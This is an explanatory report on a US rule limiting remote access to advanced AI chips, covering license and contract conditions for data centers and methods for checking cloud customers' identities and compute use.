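In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who was surprised by this: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

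The rule has the same legal force whoever drafted it, because BIS issued it. But BIS's licensing staff will have to apply terms such as "linked data centers" and answer companies' questions about them. If the staff didn't choose the wording, they may take longer to give clear answers, which many operators need before February.

Politics may explain why the rule was rushed. Stan and Johnson both note that it came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of the company's dealings with Megaspeed. Huang had returned by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues wrote that the earlier state of affairs was "not coming back".

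### The dispute over earlier rentals

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave companies from D:5 countries or Macau remote access to chips. The outcome of this dispute could determine whether some operators face penalties for past transactions, in addition to needing licenses for future ones.

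Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions, which cloud companies relied on for years. Those opinions are a strong defense for an operator that bought chips for itself and then rented them out. They help much less if a Chinese customer was really the buyer, because the headquarters test applied to that sale. They also don't help much if the 2025 statement already called for a license.

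BIS's guidance of May 2026 lets even data centers that may have received chips without a valid license keep using them, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. But that permission can be withdrawn by BIS and doesn't mean that the original shipments were lawful.

The uncertainty could discourage operators from applying for licenses. An operator would probably have to describe its existing service, including its customers and how long it had served them. If BIS considered some of that earlier activity unlawful, the application could be used as evidence against the operator. A clear promise not to penalize operators for good-faith rentals before November 19 would probably lead them to give more complete information, though it would also protect some who had ignored warning signs.

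### Early effects on the market

Within about a week, suppliers were reportedly imposing a stricter rule of their own. Sellers of Nvidia chips had told "neoclouds" that they wouldn't supply any chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in AI computing.

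BIS doesn't require sellers to avoid every data center with Chinese customers, since it allows rentals below the threshold and exempts recommender systems. But a seller can check for Chinese customers more easily than it can add up their chips across linked sites. Avoiding these data centers also removes the risk that a small Chinese customer will grow and make later shipments to the same data center unlawful without a license.

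This approach may reduce the number of rentals that BIS has to monitor, but it also penalizes neoclouds that are honest about their customers. A neocloud that admits to renting 50 H100s to a Chinese start-up could lose its supply of chips, even though the rental is lawful. Some will drop such customers, and others may stop mentioning them.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, AIAIAI.FYI reported on December 5. That is about ten times the value of Tencent's 2025 contract in Japan. The figure is an early indication of how much business the rule affects, but some of the delayed contracts could go ahead if BIS grants licenses.

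Financing has also become harder. Nanos and colleagues write that suppliers and capital markets are "putting the brakes on anything related to China". A lender's refusal can stop a new data center before BIS receives an application.

SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may train more of their models in China and run them abroad. This fits the way the threshold works, because a company can run a model at many small, unlinked sites but needs a large cluster to train an advanced one. More training in China would increase demand for Chinese chips, licensed H200s and smuggled Nvidia hardware.

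### Responses from governments

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, calls the rule "an important step" in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". But the loophole is still open for data centers in the United States and for customers abroad that stay under the threshold.

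Singapore was more cautious. The day after BIS released the rule, two Singaporean ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

According to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), Malaysian minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on December 1 that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the country's chip customers. Malaysia asked the United States for the names of the companies importing the chips.

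The US government should be able to supply many of those names from export filings, and license applications will add more. With the names, Malaysian officials could visit the buildings and question local resellers, which BIS can't easily do from abroad. But a list of importers wouldn't identify the companies renting the chips. Both governments would need the data centers' customer records for that.

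## Conditions on third-party use in licenses and contracts

BIS can put conditions on the exporter or on the data center that receives the chips. Because BIS has no contract with the companies that rent the chips, the exporter or data center then has to bind its customers to those conditions. A condition may pass through four or five documents before it reaches the person using the chips.

### From the license to the login

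Suppose a US server builder wants to ship 5,000 H100s to a data center in Saudi Arabia. BIS approves the export on the condition that no company on the Entity List uses the chips.

1. BIS puts the condition in the license. The holder is usually the exporter, and the EAR require it to tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. Under Data Center VEU, BIS sends its conditions straight to the data center in the approval letter.
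2. The data center certifies to the exporter that it will comply. For Data Center VEU, the terms in the Federal Register call for a statement on the data center's letterhead from someone who can legally bind it. The data center acknowledges that diversion is prohibited, accepts the limits on end use and agrees to visits by US officials.
3. The exporter repeats the promise in the purchase contract. It can add a right to see records and to stop deliveries if the data center breaks the condition.
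4. The data center puts a matching term in its cloud agreement with each customer.
5. A customer that resells computing time puts the term in its own contracts.

The EAR cover the first two steps in some detail and leave the rest largely to the companies. The VEU certification, for example, includes nothing about tenants, although the data center can't keep its promise about end use unless they cooperate. The exporter needs the certification only before its first shipment. If a new tenant arrives three years later, the data center may have to tell BIS, but it doesn't have to certify anything more to the exporter.

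The chain also limits who can act. Suppose a tenant sells spare hours to a start-up that turns out to belong to an Entity List company. The tenant can cut off the start-up without affecting its other clients, but the data center may have to cut off the tenant and all its clients. The exporter can stop delivering chips, and BIS can revoke the license, but neither step switches off a chip that is already running.

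### The conditions one by one

The 2024 rule imposes some Data Center VEU conditions on every approved data center and lists others only as examples of what an approval letter might contain.

A letter can bar people as well as companies. One example in the Federal Register covers individuals who work for entities or countries of concern, and another covers "any national working for or on behalf of" an Entity List party. Both depend on a person's employer. A Malaysian engineer at an Entity List company would be barred, while a Chinese citizen who works for a Norwegian hospital might not be, so an operator that checks only passports will admit some people it should bar and bar others it could admit. Every approved data center must also ensure that its chips are not used for activities restricted by part 744 of the EAR, such as work on nuclear weapons and missiles.

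A letter can also cap the computing power that the data center supplies to entities or countries of concern. The 2024 rule gave no number, but the remote access rule of November 2026 uses 12,000,000 TPP. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so someone has to convert each order into TPP and add it to what the customer already has.

The rules on subletting are less clear. The 2024 rule limits where an approved data center may use and move the hardware, but it doesn't separately ban reselling computing time. An operator still can't keep barred users out if it doesn't know who they are, so the safest solution is to forbid resale without the operator's consent.

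Applicants had to list their customers and potential customers, so an operator that has promised a customer confidentiality needs a contract term that lets it give the customer's name to BIS. This permission is harder to get from potential customers, who haven't signed a cloud agreement yet and may have asked the operator to keep their talks secret.

BIS left each applicant to set the details of logging in its own plan. But a data center that promised in its plan to record every login can't quietly stop doing so, and its tenants have to accept the recording.

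The inspection duty covers how chips are used as well as how many are present, because BIS wanted on-site reviews to guard against "both the misuse and diversion of computing resources". An inspector looking for misuse may ask what a tenant is running, and the operator needs its tenants' permission in advance to answer.

Data centers also had to report material changes promptly. If a Chinese group buys a tenant, the operator can report it only after finding out, so the contract should require the tenant to tell the operator by a fixed deadline. The contract should require the same notice if a tenant that rented chips for product recommendations starts to train a language model.

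BIS can revise, suspend or revoke all or part of a Data Center VEU approval. One tenant's conduct could therefore deprive the other tenants of new chips they were expecting. This gives the operator good reason to keep the right to suspend a tenant on suspicion.

Conditions specific to a type of chip end when that chip no longer needs a license for the data center's location. If BIS raised its performance threshold, for example, an operator might be allowed to rent older chips to customers it previously had to refuse, unless another rule applied.

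### H200s for China

The January 2026 rule on H200s is the most detailed public example of conditions on cloud customers. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the SXM H100, but has more and faster memory.

An exporter that meets the conditions gets case-by-case review for shipments from the United States to China or Macau. Sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. Alibaba might therefore get H200s for a data center in Hangzhou more easily than for one it owns in Singapore.

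The exporter has to make most of the promises, even those about what happens in the Chinese data center. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it must:

- get a description of the recipient's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for keeping out unauthorized remote users, and send it to BIS
- list the intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela
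- confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no party on the Entity List, will get remote access
- describe the physical security at the recipient's site

BIS receives a description of the recipient's KYC procedures, but not their results. The list of remote users is more useful. It should cover most of the recipient's customers, because the chips will be in China. But the list is a forecast that may be months old when the chips arrive, and the rule sets no date for updating it.

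Another condition would be hard to keep. The recipient and its cloud customers may not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user who isn't disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many Chinese companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would forbid that for any model trained on licensed H200s.

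The recipient and its customers also may not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips. A company that offered such a model as a public chatbot would have to find a way to exclude every military user.

BIS requires independent testing of the chips but not of the customers. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. It can choose a sample from each batch to test. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. This testing is a good safeguard against shipping a stronger chip under an H200 license, but it ends before the chips are used in China.

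The 50% limit caps exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, at half of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the chip went on sale there. If US customers had received 900,000 H200s, up to 450,000 could go to China and Macau. Nvidia should be able to provide the US total, but a server builder applying for its own license would probably have to ask Nvidia for it.

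BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of these certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That promise is hard to rely on because the Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS managers hadn't made sure that open checks in China and Hong Kong took place.

### What is public about the Gulf licenses

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Times of AI reports a similar approval for Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. G42's approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS doesn't publish individual licenses, so outsiders learn about those requirements mainly from the companies and their advisers.

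The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removed the UAE from Country Group D:4 on July 10 but kept a license requirement for AI chips, with exceptions. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive the chips without a license. So can G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

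The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become US companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

The UAE rule does not list terms for cloud customers, but it requires the "ultimate consignee and all end users" to be approved parties. BIS presumably means the companies that receive and use the hardware, because G42 could hardly run a cloud business if everyone who rented computing time had to be an approved party.

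G42's customers are still subject to some limits, because approval doesn't override part 744 of the EAR. Under the remote access rule in that part, G42 would need a license to supply a Chinese company with computing above the threshold, even though it can receive the chips without one.

### G42's assurance framework

G42 has described its own controls in more detail than the US government has. Its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security measures for regulated chips, has "approved" status under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, according to a company release carried by Medianet (2025). G42 had earlier formed a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, in April 2024, which the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* links to an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement.

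On February 23, 2026 (date inferred from The National, 2026), G42 announced that it intended to develop a broader Assurance Compute Framework. The framework would verify where chips were and who physically controlled them, and give a continuous view of their authorized use. G42 also planned to track computing use cryptographically at "token level", a term it didn't define. "Token" could mean a piece of text that a model processes or a digital credential.

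By late March, the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational", according to a State Department statement reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). But G42 and its US partners were still "exploring" the continuous view of its chips.

*Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, treats the framework as proof that strict controls and strong AI work can coexist. The firm discloses that its team helped design G42's environment while at another company. The paper cites the models Med42 and Jais 2, but their developers announced them in October 2023 and December 2025, before G42 announced the framework. The models show that G42's group can build AI, but they are poor evidence that the new controls would catch a barred customer.

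| Term or control | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Core42 can receive AI chips without a license | Federal Register | In force until April 6, 2027 |
| Part 744 limits on users and uses still apply | Federal Register | In force |
| Security and reporting requirements in the 2025 approvals | Commerce Department, as reported by Times of AI | Details not published |
| Staff screening, access limits, logging and separation of regulated chips | G42 | Operational, according to the State Department |
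| Location checks and a continuous view of use | G42 | Under discussion in March 2026 |
| Cryptographic tracking of computing use | G42 | Planned |

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the Gulf approvals a "plug-and-play" framework for other countries. Alvarez & Marsal is more cautious, although it has an interest in selling work on such frameworks. It notes that G42 and KAUST, a Saudi university, had support from heads of state, years to plan, and individually negotiated license conditions. Few of the next buyers will have all three. The firm estimates that a typical large project would take 12 to 36 months to set up full controls and spend a single-digit percentage of its total cost on them. For a $1 billion project, that would be $10 million to $90 million.

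### The terms KAUST gives its users

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) took ownership of 2,800 Nvidia GH200s, each of which contains an H100, in October 2025. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) confirms that BIS attached conditions to the export. Alvarez & Marsal says it oversees the system as a security consultant approved by the Commerce Department.

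KAUST's fullest public terms, *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), are a year older and cover two other systems: the CPU section of the same supercomputer and a smaller cluster called Ibex. The terms bar military, national security and intelligence work, and weapons development. The university checks users and their organizations against the US government's Consolidated Screening List and can refuse anyone whose work appears to support a military or intelligence service.

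The eligible countries under these terms include China and Russia, subject to screening and any license conditions, but not Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, so people aren't excluded simply for being Chinese.

KAUST (2025) requires an outside organization to sign up before its staff can apply for accounts. The form asks for a letter on the organization's letterhead, signed by a manager on behalf of everyone it represents. Each person then applies for an account that nobody else may use. Project leaders on the supercomputer must describe all their activities at least every three months. The university can compare these reports with the stated purpose, but the reports come from the users themselves and may be three months old.

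Under the rules in KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, users have restricted access to the GH200s while they are in a D:5 country. Each user is also limited to 64 chips (about 1 million TPP) unless they justify a larger request. The chip limit seems meant to share the machine fairly, but it would also make a large hidden training run harder.

KAUST (2026) limits a separate cloud GPU service to its own full-time staff, students and postdoctoral researchers. It must approve each user in advance, and it logs all use.

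A commercial cloud could copy the signed letter, the personal accounts and the ban on sharing them. It would have more trouble with the quarterly descriptions, because a company training a secret model won't want to explain it to its cloud provider. KAUST also loses little by refusing an outside user because its main purpose is research, and no contract can supply that advantage.

### Clauses for a rental contract

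Morrison Foerster advise data centers to reassess their contracts in light of the remote access rule. For the Norwegian operator in the earlier example, which rents out H100s near Oslo, the necessary clauses might read as follows in plain words:

1. The customer names its headquarters, its ultimate parent and everyone who owns or controls part of it. It confirms that BIS may rely on these statements.
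2. Each user has a personal account and states who employs them. The customer gives no access to anyone on a US restricted-party list or to anyone working for such a party.
3. The customer describes its planned work. It does no work on weapons or for military intelligence.
4. The customer uses no more than 700 H100s across all the operator's linked sites. The operator may lower this number to keep its total for all customers within the law.
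5. The customer doesn't resell or share computing time without written consent. Each subtenant signs these same terms directly with the operator.
6. The operator may give BIS and the chip supplier the customer's name, owners, computing volume and description of its work.
7. The operator records which accounts use which chips, and for how long, and keeps the records for five years. It doesn't read the customer's data.
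8. The operator may admit US officials or an independent auditor, without notice to the customer, and show them these records and the machines.
9. The customer gives 30 days' notice of a change in its ownership or use. If the law forbids early notice, it informs the operator within two working days of the change.
10. The operator may suspend service at once if it finds a red flag, lacks a required license or receives a request from BIS. The customer doesn't pay for the suspended time and can't claim damages for it.

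These clauses would suit a customer that stays under the threshold. If a Chinese company wanted 800 H100s, the operator would first need to get a license, and the fourth clause would then use whatever limit BIS set.

The fifth clause deals with the start-up at the end of the chain. If every subtenant has its own contract with the operator, the operator can cut off one without disconnecting the rest. But it also has to approve each one, which could take a lot of work when a customer serves thousands of small developers.

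The seventh clause has a deliberate gap. Records of accounts and hours can show that a customer used 600 chips for a month, but they may not show whether it used them to train a chatbot or rank videos. A stricter clause could let the operator examine the work itself, though many honest customers would refuse to sign it.

### Who would enforce the contract

BIS isn't a party to the rental contract and normally can't sue a tenant for breaking it, but it can still act under the EAR. A tenant that lies about its owners, knowing that the operator will pass the statement to BIS, may be violating US rules as well as its contract. The first clause includes its second sentence for this reason. But BIS has to discover the lie and then collect a fine from a company that may have no property in the United States.

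Suspension is the fastest remedy, since an operator can disable an account in minutes, but the operator then loses the rent from that account. A company like Nscale, which earned most of its 2025 revenue from one ByteDance subsidiary, would be under great pressure to accept a doubtful explanation, even if its right to suspend were clear.

It is also unsettled who should be liable when compliance fails. Alvarez & Marsal list the equipment manufacturer, the integrator, the operator, the outside overseer and the host government among the parties that share responsibility for compliance, and want future rules to divide the liability between them. Until then, a contract can require the tenant to reimburse the operator for a fine, but it can't require BIS to pursue the tenant instead.

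Privacy law restricts some disclosures more than others. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, protects information about people, so an operator can usually report that a certain company rents 700 chips but needs to take more care with a log that names the company's engineers. Alvarez & Marsal find that monitoring causes the most conflict when it involves inspecting the inputs and outputs of a customer's programs, because that can breach both confidentiality and European and Gulf rules on where data may go.

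A customer's consent can release the operator from a promise of confidentiality, but it can't override a law that forbids disclosure. This could be a serious problem for H200s in China, because the country's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese data center might supply a customer list for the license application and later be unable to give BIS the logs needed to check it.

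Operators could reduce the conflict by letting a local auditor read the records on site and report only whether the tenant had kept to the limits. BIS would learn less, but it would not have to rely on the operator's word alone. The auditor should be able to report a violation to BIS without asking the operator first.

BIS's main sanction against the operator itself is to block future chip shipments. Because this gives BIS the most influence before a delivery, exporters could divide large orders. A data center that wanted 10,000 chips might receive 2,000 at a time, with each batch sent only after its customers and records are checked. The operator would then have a reason to enforce its contracts at least until the last batch arrived, and for longer if it hoped to buy the next generation of chips.

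## Checking who the customers are and how much computing they use

A tenant can sign the Norwegian operator's contract and still lie about its ownership. Public records can often show that the tenant lied, and the operator's billing system shows how many chips the tenant has. Finding out what the tenant does with those chips is much harder without looking at its work.

### The customer file

A know-your-customer (KYC) check begins with documents. Chip exporters typically collect a company's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and some compare the answers with the local business register. For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect more:

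- the full legal name and registration number
- parent companies, subsidiaries and the people who ultimately own the customer, with each owner's percentage
- the names of directors, top executives and significant shareholders
- the intended use, and the addresses where the chips will run
- a signed statement that the work isn't for a military or for weapons of mass destruction

A cloud operator can ask its tenants for the same file and then check the names in it against US restricted-party lists. These include the Entity List, the Military End-User List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and the Denied Persons List, which covers parties that BIS has barred from US export transactions. A match on the Unverified List is less serious because it means only that BIS couldn't complete a check, but the operator should still find out why.

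A Chinese company may use several English names, so searching for its Chinese name or registration number is more reliable. Even a careful search won't find a new front company.

In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the change from November 10, 2025, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). When the change is in effect, an operator has to check the list for a customer's owners as well as the customer.

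### Following the owners upward

The remote access rule depends on the ultimate parent, which may be several companies away from the tenant. Imagine that a Cayman Islands holding company owns all of a Singapore tenant. A Dubai company owns 60% of the holding company, and a Shenzhen group owns 55% of the Dubai company. The Shenzhen group's share of the tenant is

0.55 × 0.60 = 33%

The Shenzhen group has a majority at each step where ownership is divided, so it can probably control the tenant and is probably its ultimate parent. An operator would miss the group if it looked only for an owner whose final stake in the tenant exceeds half, so it has to follow control from one company to the next.

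Each step may require a different country's register. Some registers don't list shareholders, so the operator has to ask the tenant for the missing documents. Commercial services such as WireScreen and SolidIntel can automate much of the search, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that incomplete or outdated data can hide a sophisticated buyer. They suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit these services.

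Even the owners of AI chips are hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a particular company and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Renters are probably harder to trace than owners, since a rental leaves no shipping record.

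Some sellers apparently didn't apply the headquarters test before BIS restated it in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source put the total in the hundreds of thousands, but the unit is given as chips in the headline and servers in the text. Chips seem more likely, because 200,000 servers with eight chips each would hold 1.6 million chips.

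The report described these purchases as legal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security said the headquarters test had never lapsed. Sellers therefore had to identify each buyer's ultimate parent company, even in countries where most buyers needed no license. The guidance also refers companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing a violation, which can reduce the penalty.

### BIS's warning signs

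BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives chip sellers eleven red flags to look for, grouped here by subject:

| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Buying history | No advanced AI chips before October 2022, or a large increase since then |
| Address | A home address for more chips than one person could use; an address shared with, or similar to, that of a restricted party; a law office, virtual office or shipping company in place of the end user; a buyer in a country where the chips need a license |
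| Identity | Little or no online presence, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of a website; an unknown installation address or ultimate parent; a recipient, such as a freight forwarder, whose business wouldn't need so many chips |
| Data center | No confirmation that it has enough power, cooling and space; no confirmation from a cloud provider that its users aren't headquartered in China |

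Some of these signs are very broad, since many honest AI companies didn't exist in October 2022 and others have bought far more chips since then. Inadequate power is much stronger evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, so 2,000 would need about 2 megawatts. If the building can supply only half a megawatt, most of the chips must be meant for somewhere else.

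BIS also recommends that sellers get a written statement from the data center that it can run the servers, then visit the site or send an independent auditor. New customers should provide a copy of their business license. A phone number from the wrong country or a refusal to sign a requested statement can be a warning sign.

The agency recommends extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, or 13 times the number that now triggers the remote access rule. A data center could be well below that size and still need a license for its Chinese customers.

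Since November 2026, sellers have also needed to respond differently to the red flag about Chinese users. A cloud provider that admits to having Chinese users may be acting lawfully, so the seller should ask how many chips those users rent and what they use the chips for.

### The customer rule proposed for US clouds

The remote access rule doesn't cover chips in the United States, but BIS had already proposed customer checks for US cloud providers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) applies to "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources such as servers and storage. The proposal, published on January 29, stems from a 2021 executive order against foreign hackers who rent American computers.

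Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) explains that US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own them). The minimum information includes a name, an address and the means and source of payment, according to Ankura's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*. Payment details could be particularly useful. For example, if a customer says it is an independent Singaporean company but a Shenzhen group pays its bills, the provider has good reason to ask how the two are related.

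Providers would also report transactions in which foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. According to a Mondaq article, providers would have one year after the rule became final to set up their identification programs.

The Commerce Department's proposed rule on checking cloud customers has probably never taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still discussed checks on cloud customers as something future rules might require. The proposal also rested partly on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

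The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the proposal's effects on personal and commercial privacy. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF supports the aim of stopping malicious users but argues that the measures would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive.

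These objections apply most strongly to ordinary customers. A French bakery that rents one small server for its website would have to prove its identity, just as a company that rents 5,000 H100s would. A rule limited to large rentals of AI chips would avoid most of this burden and still cover the US data centers that the remote access rule leaves out.

### Counting the computing

After identifying a customer, an operator has to establish how much computing the customer gets. Most of the necessary records already exist. Ansari notes that cloud companies track chip types, hours, power and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Their allocation logs show which account had which chips, and when.

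Avellar and Grunewald propose that operators use these records to calculate each customer's total computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips actually reach. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

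For a customer that runs 758 SXM H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, the peak speed is 989.5 trillion operations per second per chip, at 16 bits without sparsity. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 758 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This customer would take about 386 days to reach that total.

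The number of chips and the hours should be in the logs, but utilization is less certain. At 30% utilization, the total would be 1.7 × 10^24, and at 50% it would be 2.9 × 10^24. If the operator has not measured utilization, Avellar and Grunewald would let the operator use a standard assumption or estimate the computing from electricity use.

An auditor has to be careful with dashboards, because "GPU utilization" often means the share of time that a chip was busy. A chip can be busy 100% of the time while reaching only 40% of its peak speed, and using 100% in the formula would then make the total two and a half times too high. The number format also matters, because the H100's peak speed doubles at 8 bits, and so does the total at the same utilization.

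### Testing the logs

An operator could undercount a favored customer's chips in its logs, so an auditor needs to compare the logs with something else, and the bills are a good place to start. If a customer paid for 1,000 chips but the operator logged only 700 for that customer, the operator has to explain the other 300.

The auditor can also add up all the time available on the operator's chips. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". A data center records what its chips do, lets someone verify the records, and tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

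The Norwegian data center's 2,000 H100s provide 4,320,000 chip-hours in 90 days. Customers' work, repairs and idle time should account for all of them. If 5% are missing from the records, those 216,000 chip-hours are enough to run 758 H100s for almost 12 days, which could hide a period when a customer was over the license threshold.

Electricity bills are a useful second check on the operator's logs because they come from the power company. If the logs show half the chips idle for a month but power use barely falls, either the logs are wrong or something else in the building is using the electricity.

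Counters on the H100 already track operations, memory access and network traffic, so they could replace estimates of utilization. But they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against someone determined to alter the results. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls for AI chips, and that it would then take another four years before enough chips had them.

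### Capacity and total use

FLOP measures the work that chips have done, while the remote access rule's TPP threshold measures only capacity. The two can rank the same rentals very differently:

| Rental | TPP | FLOP at 40% utilization | Above the license threshold? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 H100s for two days | 15,832,000 | 6.8 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 757 H100s for one year | 11,984,824 | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |

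The year-long rental provides almost 140 times as much computing. A limit on FLOP would catch it, but BIS would have to decide the period over which to count FLOP and how operators should estimate utilization. TPP is easier to check, since an operator only needs to know which chips a customer has.

A monthly bill may not be enough to establish whether a customer exceeded the threshold. If a customer is billed for 500,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, it could have rented about 694 H100s all month, which is below the threshold, or about 1,389 for 15 days, which is well above it. An auditor needs the start and end times from the allocation logs, and should count chips that the customer reserved but left idle.

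Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, cloud providers would report each customer's total FLOP twice a year, so some of the information would be about six months old. Automatic warnings would be much faster. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers could track TPP in the same way. With a warning at 80% of the license threshold, an operator would know when a Chinese customer reached about 606 H100s and could apply for a license before supplying more than 757.

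### Comparing the stated purpose with the business

The simplest way to check a customer's purpose is to ask about its work and compare the answer with its business registration, annual reports and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research lab that uses an unusually large amount of computing.

The lab might have a good reason to use many chips, such as a large project to design proteins with AI. The operator should ask about the project before treating the lab as a suspect. Local auditors may be better at checking the answer than a cloud company's sales staff, because they know which records to trust.

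Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the computing. They also note that some weapons work may not need exceptionally large amounts of computing. Checking only the largest customers would save time but could miss some of the uses that most concern BIS.

### Recognizing work from power and network data

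Operators may be able to learn more by using software that looks for patterns in chips' power use, network traffic, memory traffic and core activity. Ansari cites earlier research in which AI training was recognized with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That research was done in a cooperative setting, using recorded activity from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Ansari's April 2026 review found no systematic test of how well such software works when customers disguise their training as something else.

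Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time for both training and other work. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

A data center full of H100s probably does much more training than that, so a larger share of the software's flags there would be correct. But they would be less useful, because training is often legal. An operator also needs to know what kind of model is on the chips, because recommender systems are exempt, and that is harder than recognizing training. The software could be more useful under a license or contract that banned all training.

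Power data alone is less informative because climate simulations and financial modeling, like AI training, can use a lot of power for long periods. Training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. Ansari found no published study of how often detection based on power alone would produce false alarms.

Scher and Thiergart, who considered governments as adversaries, also think it would probably be difficult to classify computing work from its power use. Temporary access to the customer's code could help by giving the auditor correctly labeled examples to compare with the measurements. The auditor could also rerun part of the declared work to check whether the results match. Customers would have to trust the auditor's data center with their code and data, and rerunning the work would use more chip time.

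Preventing large-scale training may be easier than recognizing it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers are only a small amount of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving the chips in a group (of 128, for example) fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could run a chatbot but would be poorly suited to joining a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though someone would have to inspect the connections. The restriction would suit customers licensed to run models, but not honest customers who want to train them.

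### Resellers and several providers

An operator can get all these calculations right and still attribute the computing to the wrong customer. If a Norwegian company rents 600 H100s and resells access to 300 of them to a Chinese company, the operator's logs will show all 600 in the Norwegian company's account.

Resellers could keep the same kinds of customer files and allocation logs as the operator. An auditor might choose a few days at random and trace the chip-hours from the operator's logs through each reseller to a named user. The extra records would cost money, and a reseller may not want to reveal its customers to an operator that could take them. An independent auditor could see the names without giving them to the operator.

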